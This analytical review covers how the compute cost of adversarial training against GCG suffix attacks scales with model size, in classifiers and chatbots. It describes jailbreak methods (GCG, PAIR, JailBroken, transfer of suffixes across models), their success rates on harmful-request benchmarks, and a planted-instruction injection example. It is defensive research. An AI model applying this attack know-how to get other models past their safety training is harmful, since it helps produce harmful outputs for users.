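The first round uses 200 attacked examples and 800 clean ones. The number of attacked examples grows by 200 each round until it reaches 800 in round four, and then stays there. By then the pool holds more attacked examples than a round needs, so the algorithm favors recent examples and those the model still gets wrong. It ranks the pool by age and by loss, averages the two ranks, and samples so that an example 140 places lower is half as likely to be chosen.

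The number of GCG iterations $k$ rises linearly during training. In round $r$ of $R$,

$$k = 8 + 56\,\frac{r}{R}$$

The number of rounds, $R$, is eight for a model with a billion parameters. For other sizes, $R$ is inversely proportional to the number of parameters, with a minimum of 5 and a maximum of 60.

| Parameters | Rounds | GCG iterations in round five | Newly attacked examples in the full run |
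|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6 million | 60 | 13 | 12,000 |
| 1 billion | 8 | 43 | 1,600 |
| 11.6 billion | 5 | 64 | 1,000 |

The schedule was meant to use similar amounts of compute at every size, but the limits on $R$ prevent this for the smallest and largest models. A full run takes well over a hundred times as many FLOPs for the largest model as for the smallest. The smallest would need around a thousand rounds, instead of 60, to match the billion-parameter model's compute.

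By round five, the largest model trains on examples from attacks five times as long as those used against the smallest model. If longer attacks produce more useful examples, larger models will seem to learn more per round for a reason unrelated to their size.

### Counting the compute of a round

Howe and colleagues count the forward and backward passes in each round and convert them to FLOPs, using 2N per token for a forward pass and 4N for a backward pass, where N is the number of parameters. Suppose a billion-parameter model is in round five and every email is 300 tokens long. A forward pass then takes $6 \times 10^{11}$ FLOPs. Each GCG iteration uses about 131 forward passes, so attacking 200 emails for 43 iterations each takes about $7 \times 10^{17}$ FLOPs. Training on 1,000 emails takes $1.8 \times 10^{15}$ FLOPs, less than 0.3% of the compute used for the attack.

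Without reuse of computation, the whole round takes about 0.04% of the model's pretraining compute. The search takes a smaller share of the compute in the first round, when attacks run for about eight iterations, but it still uses roughly 70 times as much as the training step.

The paper is inconsistent about the number of training examples per round. The appendix on the recipe gives a constant 1,000, while the appendix on compute says the number grows. In the blog post's version of the method, the training set started with 2,000 clean examples and gained 200 attacked ones every round. The discrepancy hardly affects the compute totals because most of the compute goes to the search.

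### Fewer rounds, more FLOPs

The preprint has the clearest figures for early training. Before the first round, a 12-iteration GCG attack on the Spam task succeeded more than half the time against all but one of the models, and more than 75% of the time against the smallest three. After five rounds, or 5,000 training examples, it succeeded less than 10% of the time against every model and at most 1% of the time against the largest three. These are medians over three random seeds, and the test attack was weak. In the 2025 paper's tougher tests, the attack success rate on several tasks fell from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds, and further training brought it below 5% for models of every size.

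Larger models needed fewer rounds but more FLOPs than smaller ones to reach the same attack success rate. The pattern holds in all four comparisons that Howe and colleagues plot: Pythia on Spam and IMDB, and Qwen2.5 on Spam and Harmless.

Canale's reanalysis of the released data allows an estimate of the size of the effect for Spam. It covers eight Pythia models with up to 2.6 billion parameters, and the target is an attack success rate of 10% under 128 iterations. In the table below, the ratio of training examples comes from Canale's fitted trend, and the FLOP figures are calculated from the relative compute Canale reports.

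| | 7.6 million parameters | 2.6 billion parameters | Large relative to small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples (large model = 1) | 12 | 1 | one twelfth |
| Adversarial-training FLOPs | $4 \times 10^{16}$ | $1.4 \times 10^{18}$ | 34 times |
| Pretraining FLOPs | $1.4 \times 10^{19}$ | $4.7 \times 10^{21}$ | 340 times |
| Relative compute | 0.3% | 0.03% | one tenth |

Larger models need fewer rounds of adversarial training before attack success falls, but more FLOPs. The larger model needs a twelfth as many examples, but each pass through it takes about 340 times as much compute. Larger models also need less relative compute, though this reduction is slightly smaller than the reduction in examples, probably because their examples came from longer attacks.

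These ratios are rough. The released data include only two evaluated runs per size for Spam, and the researchers tested checkpoints only every few rounds. Models with more than about 1.6 billion parameters trained for only five rounds, so needing two rounds instead of one doubles the number of examples they need.

Relative compute is harder to interpret for Qwen2.5. Alibaba hasn't published how much text each size was pretrained on, so Howe and colleagues estimate 18 trillion tokens for the smallest model and 10.5 trillion for the others. The smallest model's relative compute is therefore about 40% lower than it would be with the same pretraining data as the rest. Relative compute also isn't comparable between the two families. The larger Qwen2.5 models were pretrained on 35 times as much text as Pythia, so the same attack on one of them uses one thirty-fifth as large a share of pretraining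 compute as it does on a Pythia model of the same size.

The most useful measure of efficiency depends on which resource is scarce. If people have to write the attacks by hand, the number of examples is the main limiting factor, and the blog post describes the advantage of bigger models in that case as profound. With an automated search such as GCG, compute is the main limiting factor, and the smaller model takes fewer FLOPs to harden. Relative compute is useful to a developer who has already chosen a model size and wants to know how much adversarial training will add to the total compute.

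By any of these measures, adversarial training improved robustness with less compute than increasing model size did. Size helped most on the preprint's film-review task, where raising pretraining compute about thirtyfold lowered the success rate of a fixed GCG attack from 99% to 15%. Adversarial training lowered attack success from 95% to 2% using less than 2% of pretraining compute.

Larger models also kept more of their robustness when the ten tokens appeared near the end of the text instead of after it, but no model reliably resisted tokens placed at the start.

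### A head start or faster learning

A larger model can need fewer rounds because it is more robust before adversarial training begins or because it improves more with each round. The blog post claimed that bigger models improve more with each round ("consistently learn faster") and end up more robust, based on Pythia models with up to a billion parameters. In one film-review experiment, the models were trained against 10-iteration attacks and tested against 30-iteration attacks. Attack success against the smaller models leveled off at around 50% after ten rounds, while success against the larger models fell to 50% after three rounds and below 20% after ten.

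Two models can learn at the same rate even when attack success falls by many more percentage points for one than for the other. Suppose each round of training cuts the attacker's odds of success to a third. If attacks on a small model start with a 99% success rate (odds of 99 to 1), the rate falls to 97% after one round and 92% after two. If attacks on a large model start at 50% (even odds), the rate falls to 25% and then 10%. Over the two rounds, attack success drops by 7 points for the small model and 40 points for the large one.

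Varying the target can distinguish the two explanations. The next table compares three hypothetical models. Attacks on the small model start with a 90% success rate, and each round cuts the attacker's odds to a third. The first large model starts at 50% and improves at the same rate. The second starts at 90%, but each round cuts the odds to a ninth.

| Target | Small model | Large model with a head start | Large model that learns faster |
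|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success of 10% | 4 rounds | 2 rounds | 2 rounds |
| Attack success of 1.2% | 6 rounds | 4 rounds | 3 rounds |
| Attack success of 0.14% | 8 rounds | 6 rounds | 4 rounds |
| Odds cut to a ninth of their starting value | 2 rounds | 2 rounds | 1 round |

At the 10% target, the two large models need the same number of rounds. As the target gets stricter, the model with the head start still needs two fewer rounds than the small model, which is a shrinking share of the total, while the faster learner always needs half as many rounds as the small model. Under the relative target in the last row, only the faster learner needs fewer rounds than the small model. If both large models are ten times the size of the small one, neither saves FLOPs at any of these targets.

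The 2025 paper supports the explanation that larger models end up more robust because they start out more robust. Howe and colleagues found that models of all sizes improved at similar rates from their starting points. Larger Pythia models kept their initial advantage throughout adversarial training but did not widen it. Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took similar numbers of attack iterations to fool before training, and they still differed less than the Pythia models afterward. If size itself made learning much faster, the differences among the Qwen2.5 models should have grown.

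The change in recipe probably partly explains why the conclusion changed. The blog post's models trained against attacks of fixed strength, which stop causing errors once a model becomes robust to them, so the small models may have stopped improving because they ran out of useful examples. Small models also got below 5% when training was longer and attack strength increased over time.

The 2025 finding is not conclusive. The claim of "similar rates" is based on reading plotted curves, without a fitted learning rate for each model size. Larger models also faced stronger attacks in the early rounds. If those attacks produced more useful examples, equal progress per round would mean that larger models learned less from examples of equal quality. The imaginary case also assumes that each round cuts the odds by a constant factor. If progress instead slows so that the odds fall as a power of the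 number of rounds, two curves with the same exponent differ by a constant factor in the number of rounds needed to reach any target, and a stricter target no longer distinguishes the explanations.

Canale's fits for Spam do not settle whether larger models' advantage is a head start. Their advantage in relative compute shrinks when the target tightens from 20% to 10%, as expected from a head start, but not when it tightens to 5%, and the differences are small compared with the uncertainty. Differences in training schedule, however, are unlikely to explain the whole advantage in sample efficiency. The four smallest models all had 60 rounds and the same increase in attack strength, yet in the fits the larger ones among them reached the target with less compute relative to pretraining, and so in fewer rounds. This comparison includes only eight runs and models of up to 124 million parameters.

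A separate experiment by Canale used one recipe at every size and tested a relative target. It used ordinary fine-tuning on two-choice questions to correct unwanted answers in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. It involved no attack, so it bears on adversarial training only by analogy. On questions about common misconceptions, the smallest model initially gave false answers 53% of the time and the largest 12%. To reach the target of 10%, the smallest model had to eliminate four fifths of its errors and the largest only a sixth.

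With that fixed target, a model ten times larger needed about 88% fewer examples. Much of that saving came from larger models starting closer to the target. When Canale instead measured how many examples each model needed to halve its own error rate, the saving fell to about 63%, with an uncertainty range that just reached zero.

The result was different for questions about a model's stated dispositions, such as whether it would want power or resist correction. Before training, models of all sizes gave risky answers between 37% and 48% of the time, with no clear trend by size, so larger models had no head start. A tenfold larger model still needed about 70% fewer examples under either kind of target, so larger models can learn some kinds of correction faster. Most of that advantage appeared among the smaller models, though, and Canale's curved fit suggests that it may be close to zero at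 72 billion parameters.

The available data suggest that larger classifiers are more sample-efficient in adversarial training because they are more robust when it begins. This makes their advantage less dependable, because the initial difference in robustness varies by task and model family.

### From classifiers to chatbots

Howe and colleagues also ran GCG against Qwen2.5 models that write replies, using StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests that a model should refuse, such as how to plan a home invasion or file a fake insurance claim. Robustness improved steadily with size, without the reversals seen among classifiers that had no adversarial training. The researchers conjecture that safety training caused this. If larger models learn more from each safety example, the same amount of training would leave them more robust.

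The conjecture is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it, because the researchers tested finished models and did not vary their safety training. The larger models did better before the attack, so part of their higher score afterward may come from already refusing more requests. The researchers' classifier results also suggest that the larger models may have been harder to attack before safety training and kept that advantage.

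Another test of Qwen2.5 chatbots had less even results. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compares versions with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests. The larger models were much better protected against GCG but almost as vulnerable as the small ones to JailBroken, a jailbreak method that takes little compute. The comparison measures risk against the attacker's compute, so some of the protection against GCG comes from larger models taking more compute to run. If safety training made larger models more robust in general, we would expect them to resist JailBroken better too.

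*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tests three reward models, which score chatbot replies, without adversarial training. They come from one series, have 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and were all trained on 26 million human or machine preferences between replies. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust, but attacks that insert sentences succeeded more often as size increased. Robustness also varied irregularly with size among classifiers before adversarial training. The reward model results are consistent with safety training having caused the steady trend on StrongREJECT.

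A direct test of that idea would train pretrained models of several sizes on the same attacked requests and track how quickly each learns to refuse them. Canale's fine-tuning experiment had much of this design, with one recipe for every size and repeated measurements during training. Canale originally included jailbreaks built from fixed templates but dropped them before registering the study.

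## How fast the cost of language-model robustness grows with size

Howe and colleagues found that larger Pythia classifiers take more compute to make robust, but they did not estimate how fast that compute grows with model size. Canale fitted an exponent to their released data, which include the compute used in every round and the attack success rate at each tested checkpoint. Before looking at any outcome, Canale publicly registered how to measure the compute needed for robustness, the analysis code and the decision rule. The direction of the trend was already published and could have influenced the design, but registration prevented Canale from choosing a target or a statistical method after seeing which exponent each one gave.

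### Measuring the cost of a fixed target

The cost of a run is the total compute, including attack search, that it has used when the model meets Canale's target. The target is attack success of at most 10% under 128 GCG iterations, confirmed at the next tested checkpoint, with clean accuracy nearly unchanged. Without the condition on clean accuracy, a filter that labeled every email as spam would pass, since no attack could change its answer. Each test uses 500 examples, so chance can easily move a 10% result by a percentage point or more.

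Howe and colleagues tested only some of the checkpoints, so the exact compute needed to bring a model's attack success rate down to 10% is unknown. For example, if attacks succeed 14% of the time after round 12 and 7% after round 16, the compute needed lies between the total used through round 12 and the total used through round 16. The midpoint would be a guess, and its error could be serious for the largest models, which trained for only five rounds.

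Canale's fit works with the intervals themselves. It assumes that the logarithm of the cost $B$ follows a straight line in the logarithm of model size, plus normally distributed noise:

$$\ln B = a + \alpha \ln N + \varepsilon$$

If run $i$ has a cost between $L_i$ and $U_i$, the model gives that outcome the probability

$$P_i = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln U_i - a - \alpha \ln N_i}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln L_i - a - \alpha \ln N_i}{\sigma}\right)$$

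where $\sigma$ is the typical size of the noise and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The fit picks the $a$, $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ that make the product of all the $P_i$ as large as possible. A wide interval constrains the line only loosely. If a run never reaches the target, $U_i$ is infinite and the first term equals 1, so the run still counts as evidence of a high cost.

The uncertainty range for $\alpha$ contains every value that fits almost as well as the best one. With so few runs, the textbook cutoff for "almost" is too strict. In simulations of the same design, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true exponent only 90 to 92% of the time. Canale used a looser cutoff based on Student's t distribution, which raised coverage to between 93 and 96%.

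### The result for spam filters

The main analysis covers 16 runs on the Spam task, two for each of eight model sizes, and all reached the target. The compute needed to reach it grew with model size $N$ as $N^{0.60}$ (95% interval for the exponent: 0.42 to 0.78), while the number of training examples needed fell as $N^{-0.42}$ (−0.52 to −0.31). Adversarial training compute as a share of pretraining compute fell as $N^{-0.40}$, from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

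The largest model has 342 times as many parameters as the smallest. Raising 342 to each exponent gives the difference between them:

| | Model 10 times larger | Model 342 times larger | Range from the 95% interval, at 342 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 4.0 times | 33 times | 12 to 95 times |
| Training examples | 0.38 times | one twelfth | 1/21 to 1/6 |
| Share of pretraining compute | 0.40 times | one tenth | 1/29 to 1/4 |

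The number of examples falls as $N^{-0.42}$, so total compute would grow as $N^{0.58}$ if compute per example grew exactly as $N$. The measured exponent, 0.60, is almost the same, so average attack length must have been about the same at every model size by the time the models reached the target.

The estimate did not depend much on any one size. Leaving out each size in turn gave exponents from 0.55 to 0.66, and a fit without the largest model predicted that model's cost to within the margin of error. Targets of 5% and 20% gave 0.58 and 0.47. Weaker test attacks, with either 32 or 64 iterations, gave 0.50, and dropping the confirmation at the next checkpoint gave 0.61. The exponent was 0.45 when Canale left out the parameters of the table that turns tokens into vectors. That table makes up a much larger share of a small model than of a large one, so leaving it out widens the range of sizes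 without changing the costs.

### Three other tasks and a weaker attack

Canale ran the same analysis on three more tasks, leaving out any model that scored below 90% on clean inputs. That removed the smallest model from IMDB and WordLength.

| Task | Sizes | Runs | Compute exponent | 95% interval | Compute for a model 10 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 8 | 16 | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 | 4.0 times |
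| IMDB | 7 | 14 | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 2.2 times |
| PasswordMatch | 8 | 33 | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 | 2.5 times |
| WordLength | 7 | 35 | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 | 3.1 times |

On every task, larger models needed more compute, but compute grew more slowly than model size. The intervals overlap too much to rank the tasks.

On WordLength, larger models were no more robust than smaller ones before adversarial training, so a head start can't explain why the compute needed to harden them grew more slowly than $N$. Either larger models learned more from each round, or the training schedule favored them. The exponent is lowest on IMDB, where size helped most before training, as one would expect if a head start also contributes.

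The exponents also depend on the attack used in training. Howe and colleagues trained a second set of models with RandomToken, an attack that appends ten random tokens and retries until the model errs or the attempts run out. The attack was allowed 1,024 attempts per example at the start of training and 2,048 by the end, and the smallest models trained for 250 rounds. After this training, no model of any size reached the 10% target against GCG, and the lowest attack success rates were between 15% and 35%.

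In the fit, every $U_i$ is then infinite, and raising the line makes the data more probable whatever the line's slope, so the data can't determine an exponent. Small models even gained more from this training than large ones. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models mostly learned to cope with odd suffixes in general, and that larger models had little left to gain from such a simple lesson.

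### The budget behind the verdict

Canale's verdict for Spam is "scaling helps" because the yardstick is a budget that grows with the model, not absolute FLOPs as in Howe and colleagues' comparison. If the budget grows as $N^{\beta}$, the share of it that adversarial training uses changes as

$$\frac{N^{\alpha}}{N^{\beta}} = N^{\alpha-\beta}$$

For Pythia, Canale took pretraining compute as the budget, so $\beta = 1$. Canale concludes that scaling helps if the whole uncertainty interval for $\alpha$ lies below 0.9. If it lies between 0.9 and 1.1, the cost grows about as fast as the budget, and if it lies above 1.1, Canale calls the result "alignment debt". Any other result is undetermined. Because each of the eight analyses could give a wrong verdict, Canale used wider intervals that should all be correct together 95% of the time. The interval for Spam runs from 0.30 to 0.89, so its upper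 end is only 0.01 below the threshold for concluding that scaling helps.

For other budgets, the threshold is $\beta$ instead of 1. The next table applies the rule to a fixed amount of compute ($\beta = 0$) and to pretraining data that grows in proportion to model size ($\beta = 2$).

| Task | Wider interval | Fixed budget | Budget grows as $N$ | Budget grows as $N^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.30 to 0.89 | Debt | Scaling helps | Scaling helps |
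| IMDB | −0.02 to 0.68 | Undetermined | Scaling helps | Scaling helps |
| PasswordMatch | 0.16 to 0.62 | Debt | Scaling helps | Scaling helps |
| WordLength | 0.03 to 0.93 | Undetermined | Undetermined | Scaling helps |

With a fixed budget, Canale's rule agrees with Howe and colleagues on Spam.

A budget that grows as $N^2$ makes the test very easy to pass. On Spam, the share of the budget would fall as $N^{-1.4}$, to about 1/3,500 of its initial value across the 342-fold range of model sizes. Even an exponent of 1.5 would count as "scaling helps", although a larger model would then need more adversarial examples or longer attacks than a smaller one.

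How fast pretraining compute grows with model size depends on how developers choose the amount of data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, which gives $\beta = 2$. Many later studies agree, according to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), and *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) found the same pattern in two sets of models. *Skaling* (2026) disputes this because, in its fits, the best number of tokens per parameter falls as compute grows, so $\beta$ would be below 2 even for developers who follow the optimum.

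Most developers train small models on far more data than the compute-optimal amount because a small model is cheaper to run afterward. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts the optimum at about 20 tokens per parameter and Meta's LLaMA-3 8B at roughly 1,900. That ratio means about 95 times as much pretraining compute for a model of the same size, so the same adversarial training would be a 95th as large relative to pretraining.

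*Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) surveyed 257 base models. Among dense models, which use all their parameters on every token, the median was about 6,800 training tokens per parameter below a billion parameters, 1,040 between 1 and 10 billion, and 210 between 10 and 100 billion. If typical sizes in neighboring groups differ by a factor of ten, a tenfold larger model trains on 1.5 to 2 times as much data, and $\beta$ is between about 1.2 and 1.3. Some model families use the same amount of data at every size. Alibaba reportedly trained every Qwen3 model on 36 trillion tokens (*Memory vs. Context?*, 2026), which makes $\beta$ equal to 1, as it is for Pythia. Canale's choice is therefore closer to current practice than $\beta = 2$, but somewhat less favorable to large models than a value based on the survey would be.

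For someone building a spam filter, comparing models at a fixed compute budget is more useful, because a larger model takes more compute to adversarially train and to run on each email. The smallest Pythia model classifies at least 98.0% of clean emails correctly, compared with 99.0% for the 11.6-billion-parameter model.

### The training schedule as a rival explanation

Canale's main reservation is that the training recipe changed with model size, so small models were trained for many more rounds on weak attacks. If those rounds added little robustness, the results overstate how much training small models need, and the true exponent is higher than 0.60.

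This effect could be large enough to produce the whole result. The smallest model first trains on 19-iteration attacks in round 12, and the largest does so in round one. Suppose that a model of any size reaches the target once its training attacks reach a certain strength. The large model would then need a twelfth of the rounds, which is the measured ratio. Its total compute would be 342/12, or 28.5, times that of the small one, and the exponent would be

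$$\alpha = \frac{\ln 28.5}{\ln 342} \approx 0.57$$

even if size had no effect on learning. The nearly constant average attack length at the target fits this explanation too.

If only the schedule mattered, the compute needed by the four smallest models, which shared one schedule, would grow as $N$. Canale's estimate of the exponent for these models is 0.25, with an interval of −0.37 to 0.87, whose upper limit is just below 1. So size probably has some effect of its own, at least among very small models. But the interval is too wide to show whether the exponent for a uniform recipe is nearer to 0.3 or to 0.8. Training the smallest models on the five-round schedule would test the schedule's effect with little compute. If they reached the target in about as many rounds as the largest model, the apparent gain in sample efficiency would come from the schedule.

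Spam passed so narrowly that even a small downward bias could change the verdict. The interval may also be too narrow. With two seeds per size, the runs scatter around the fitted line by a factor of about 1.8. The fit treats all 16 runs as independent, but both runs at each size start from the same pretrained model. If one of those models is unusually robust, both of its runs will tend to fall below the line. Canale calculates that estimating an exponent to within 0.1, with eight sizes over a similar range, would require knowing the cost at each size to within about 19%.

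### Beyond 2.6 billion parameters

The exponent may also rise for larger models. Canale proves that if a cost is the sum of several power laws, its effective exponent increases with size, because the fastest-growing term makes up a growing share of the total. A single power law fitted to small models then underestimates the cost for large ones.

This could happen because of the compute needed for testing. Canale's measure leaves it out, but a developer has to test a model to know that it has reached the target. One test with 128 iterations on 500 emails takes 64,000 attack iterations, while a five-round training run takes about 42,000. Testing compute grows as $N$, since the number of iterations is fixed. If hardening ($N^{0.60}$) and testing ($N$) took equal compute at some size, the total would grow as $N^{0.80}$ near that size and as $N^{0.89}$ near ten times that size.

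In the Spam data, the growth rate of hardening alone seems to rise with size, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.06). Canale's fine-tuning experiment on Qwen2.5, which involved no attacks, showed a clearer rise. The compute needed to correct risky stated dispositions grew as $N^{0.48}$ from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, but as $N^{0.71}$ from 3 billion upward.

If the Spam fit holds up to 70 billion parameters, 27 times the size of the largest model tested, hardening a model of that size would take 4 to 13 times as much compute as hardening the largest one tested, based on the 95% interval. If the exponent rose to 1 above 2.6 billion parameters, it would take 27 times as much, and hardening compute would stop falling as a share of pretraining compute.

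## Robustness measured by what an attack costs

Canale's exponents describe how much compute a developer needs to bring attack success down to 10% under a test attack of fixed length. One can also fix the success rate and ask how much compute an attacker needs to reach it. Security researchers call the effort needed to break a system its work factor. A model that attackers can break may still be safe enough if breaking it takes more compute than the result is worth.

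### Attack compute against training compute

Howe and colleagues measured how much compute it took to attack the classifiers they had adversarially trained with GCG. They attacked 500 held-out examples at each tested checkpoint and recorded how many iterations it took for 2% of the attacks to succeed, interpolating when the success rate jumped past 2%. They converted the iterations to FLOPs per example. They then plotted each checkpoint as a point, with the compute used so far for adversarial training on the horizontal axis and the compute needed to attack one example on the vertical axis. Both axes are logarithmic, and in the main plot both are fractions of pretraining compute.

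On the Spam task, the attacker's compute rises with training compute at every model size, but always with a slope below 1. If the slope is $\beta$, attack compute $A$ grows with training compute $D$ as

$$A \propto D^{\beta}$$

Doubling $D$ therefore multiplies $A$ by $2^{\beta}$. The slopes in this table are illustrative.

| Slope | Attack compute after the developer doubles training compute | Training compute needed to double attack compute |
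|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 4 times |
| 0.8 | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 2 times |

With any slope below 1, the attacker gains when both sides double their compute. How much depends on a second relationship. Howe and colleagues found that the odds of success grow roughly as a power of attack compute $\kappa$:

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = 10^{b}\,\kappa^{a}$$

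where $\rho$ is the success rate and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. Suppose $a = 1$ and the slope is 0.5. After both sides double, the attacker has 1.4 times the compute needed for a 2% success rate, and the rate rises to 2.8%. After ten doublings on each side, it reaches about 40%. At a slope of 1, it would stay at 2%.

Adversarial training still helps a lot against an attacker whose compute stays the same. On Spam, an attack that used a millionth of the model's pretraining compute on each email succeeded half the time before adversarial training and less than 10% of the time after a little of it. The slope is lower when the attack differs from the one used in training, for example when the attacker puts the ten tokens near the end of the text instead of after it.

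### One training run, many attacks

In a February 2025 version of the paper, Howe and colleagues plot adversarial training compute and attack compute as fractions of pretraining compute. The first ranges from roughly $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-2}$, and the second from roughly $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-6}$. At the middle of both ranges, adversarial training takes 10,000 times as much compute as attacking one email. Adam Gleave, one of the researchers, pointed to this gap in the 2024 talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* and called the balance "very offense dominated".

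The two figures are not directly comparable, however, because the developer trains the filter once to protect every email it later reads, while the attacker must spend compute on each email. GCG here builds a separate suffix for each one. At a 2% success rate, an attacker must attack about 50 emails on average to get one past the filter. With the mid-range figures, attacking 50 emails takes $5 \times 10^{-6}$ of pretraining compute, or 1/200 of what the developer used. A spammer who attacks 10,000 emails uses as much compute as the developer did and gets about 200 of them past the filter.

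Which side uses more compute depends on how many inputs are attacked. If a filter faces a constant stream of attacks, the attackers may together use more compute than it took to train the filter. The comparison is much less favorable to the defender when the filter guards against a single disastrous failure.

### Whether larger models give defenders the advantage

On the Spam plot, the curves for larger models lie further up and to the left, which means that after the same relative amount of adversarial training, attacking a larger model takes a larger share of its pretraining compute. Howe and colleagues conclude that if this trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model will eventually take more compute than defending it. Gleave was less hopeful in a talk. Based on the earlier results, Gleave thought the balance between attack and defense changed little with model size, since larger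 models are harder to exploit but also more valuable targets.

The shift is not simply a result of larger models taking more compute to run, because dividing by pretraining compute removes that effect. Plots in absolute FLOPs would not remove it. If size made no difference to resistance, the relative curves would coincide, but in absolute terms

$$A \propto N^{1-\beta} D^{\beta}$$

With a slope of 0.5, a model 100 times larger would take ten times as much compute to attack after the same absolute amount of training, even though it would be no more resistant.

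The training schedule may also explain part of this shift, and it is Canale's main reservation about the Spam exponent. If the small models learned little from their many early rounds, their curves lie too far to the right.

The predicted crossover is also far outside the measured range. The Spam curves stop at 6.7 billion parameters, and the tests stop at 128 GCG iterations per example. A full training run for the largest Pythia model uses about 42,000 iterations to find adversarial examples, so an attack on one email would have to run more than 300 times as long as the longest one tested to use as much compute.

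There is no strong reason to expect a steady shift, because any shift depends largely on how robust models are before adversarial training, which varies by task and model family. A steady shift is possible, but the evidence for it is a single trend, observed in one model family under one kind of attack.

Attackers can also improve in ways that a FLOP count for a fixed attack does not measure. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) studied attacks in which one language model tries to talk another into misbehaving, and found that success depended on the gap in general ability between the two. A fixed attacker becomes less effective as its targets improve, but an attacker who switches to a stronger model can restore its success rate.

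### How much compute it takes to break larger chatbots

*Risk Under Pressure* applies the same idea to chatbots. The researchers ran attacks of up to ten steps on 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and added up the FLOPs. They used GCG, the template-based JailBroken, and PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request after each refusal. Their main measure is the average compute per request at the point where at least half of the requests have succeeded. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5, in trillions of FLOPs.

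| Attack | 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion | Increase, smallest to largest | Success within ten steps, smallest to largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20.0 | 173.7 | 399.7 | 20 times | 99% to 73% |
| PAIR | 15.5 | 33.9 | 38.9 | 2.5 times | 99% to 97% |
| JailBroken | 8.2 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 2.8 times | 99% to 94% |

On a second set of requests, JailbreakBench, the increases were 19.8 times for GCG and 2.7 times for JailBroken.

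Much of the 20-fold increase comes from the compute needed to run larger models, though the researchers take it as a sign that these models are more resistant to GCG. The largest model has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest, and each GCG step takes as much compute as about 131 forward passes through the target model, plus generating one reply. Each step also includes a check by a separate judge model of fixed size. The paper gives the judge's input as about 2,000 tokens, but processing that many would take more compute than the total reported for the smallest model, so the figure may be in characters. The reported totals are consistent with the judge using 4 to 8 trillion FLOPs per step.

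On that assumption, a GCG step takes about 10 to 12 times as much compute against the largest model as against the smallest. The remaining factor of roughly 1.7 to 2 comes from the extra steps needed, and this is the part that reflects resistance. A JailBroken step runs the target only once, so the judge accounts for much of the compute, and a step takes only 1.4 to 1.8 times as much against the largest model. This leaves a factor of about 1.5 to 2 for the extra steps.

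By this rough estimate, the larger model withstands up to about twice as many steps under either attack. Most of the difference between 20 and 2.8 comes from how often each attack runs the target model. The success rates after ten steps are better evidence that the largest model resists GCG more than JailBroken, because they don't depend on how much compute a step takes. At that point, GCG had failed on about a quarter of the requests to the largest model, compared with 6% for JailBroken.

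An attacker may also be able to avoid the compute needed to run a large model by building the attack on a smaller one. GCG suffixes built on the smallest Qwen2.5 model succeeded against Qwen3-8B on 15% of HarmBench requests and 6% of JailbreakBench requests. Further search on the small model did not raise success much. The compute needed to run a model therefore protects it less reliably than resistance to attacks does.

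Comparisons at one size avoid most of this problem. Tulu 3 is an open 8-billion-parameter model with published checkpoints from each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the base model on example replies, raised the compute that the JailBroken attack needed from 9.2 to 52.4 trillion FLOPs. This 5.7-fold increase is twice the increase from making Qwen2.5 15 times larger. Later training on preferences and on tasks with checkable answers lowered the compute needed to 25.7 trillion FLOPs.

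These results don't measure the return on adversarial training, because the researchers didn't vary how much of it the models received. The nearest case is Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version of Qwen3-4B trained by reinforcement learning on adversarial prompts in ordinary language. It took 43% more compute to break than the original with PAIR and 16% more with JailBroken. It was easier to break with GCG, which reached 50% success against it but never did so against the original within ten steps. As with Howe and colleagues' classifiers, the protection was weaker against an unfamiliar attack. The researchers tested this at only one model size.

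### Compute used at inference

A developer can also make attacks harder by using more compute at inference, when the model answers. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer while attackers used longer prompts, more attempts or more search steps. The models had no adversarial training for these tasks. When the rules were clear, as in an arithmetic problem with a planted instruction to give a wrong answer, the attack success rate often fell toward zero as the models reasoned for longer. For harmful requests, the rate did not always fall, because attackers could find wordings that did not clearly break a rule.

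Attacks on images were also harder to defend against. McDonald and colleagues point out that attacks on the image-reading version of o1 succeeded 46% of the time at first and still succeeded 39% of the time with the most reasoning shown. They suggest that a model can't reason its way to the right answer if the attack has already corrupted the visual information it relies on. In one of their examples, ordinary LLaVA described an attacked photograph of a water bird as an abstract picture of a person swimming. They hypothesize that inference compute helps more when training has included data similar to the attacked input, as adversarial training does.

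The experiment tested three versions of LLaVA. An attacker altered an image with PGD until the model gave a chosen wrong answer about an object's shape, color or texture. The defense added an instruction to trust a correct text description over the image, and repeated the description to use more compute. The table gives the average number of PGD steps the attack needed to succeed across 12 cases, with the image perturbation capped at 64/255, a very large limit.

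| Model | Adversarial training | No instruction | Description given once | Description given five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | None | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| LLaVA with FARE's image encoder | Short fine-tuning | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Δ²LLaVA | Web-scale pretraining and further training | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |

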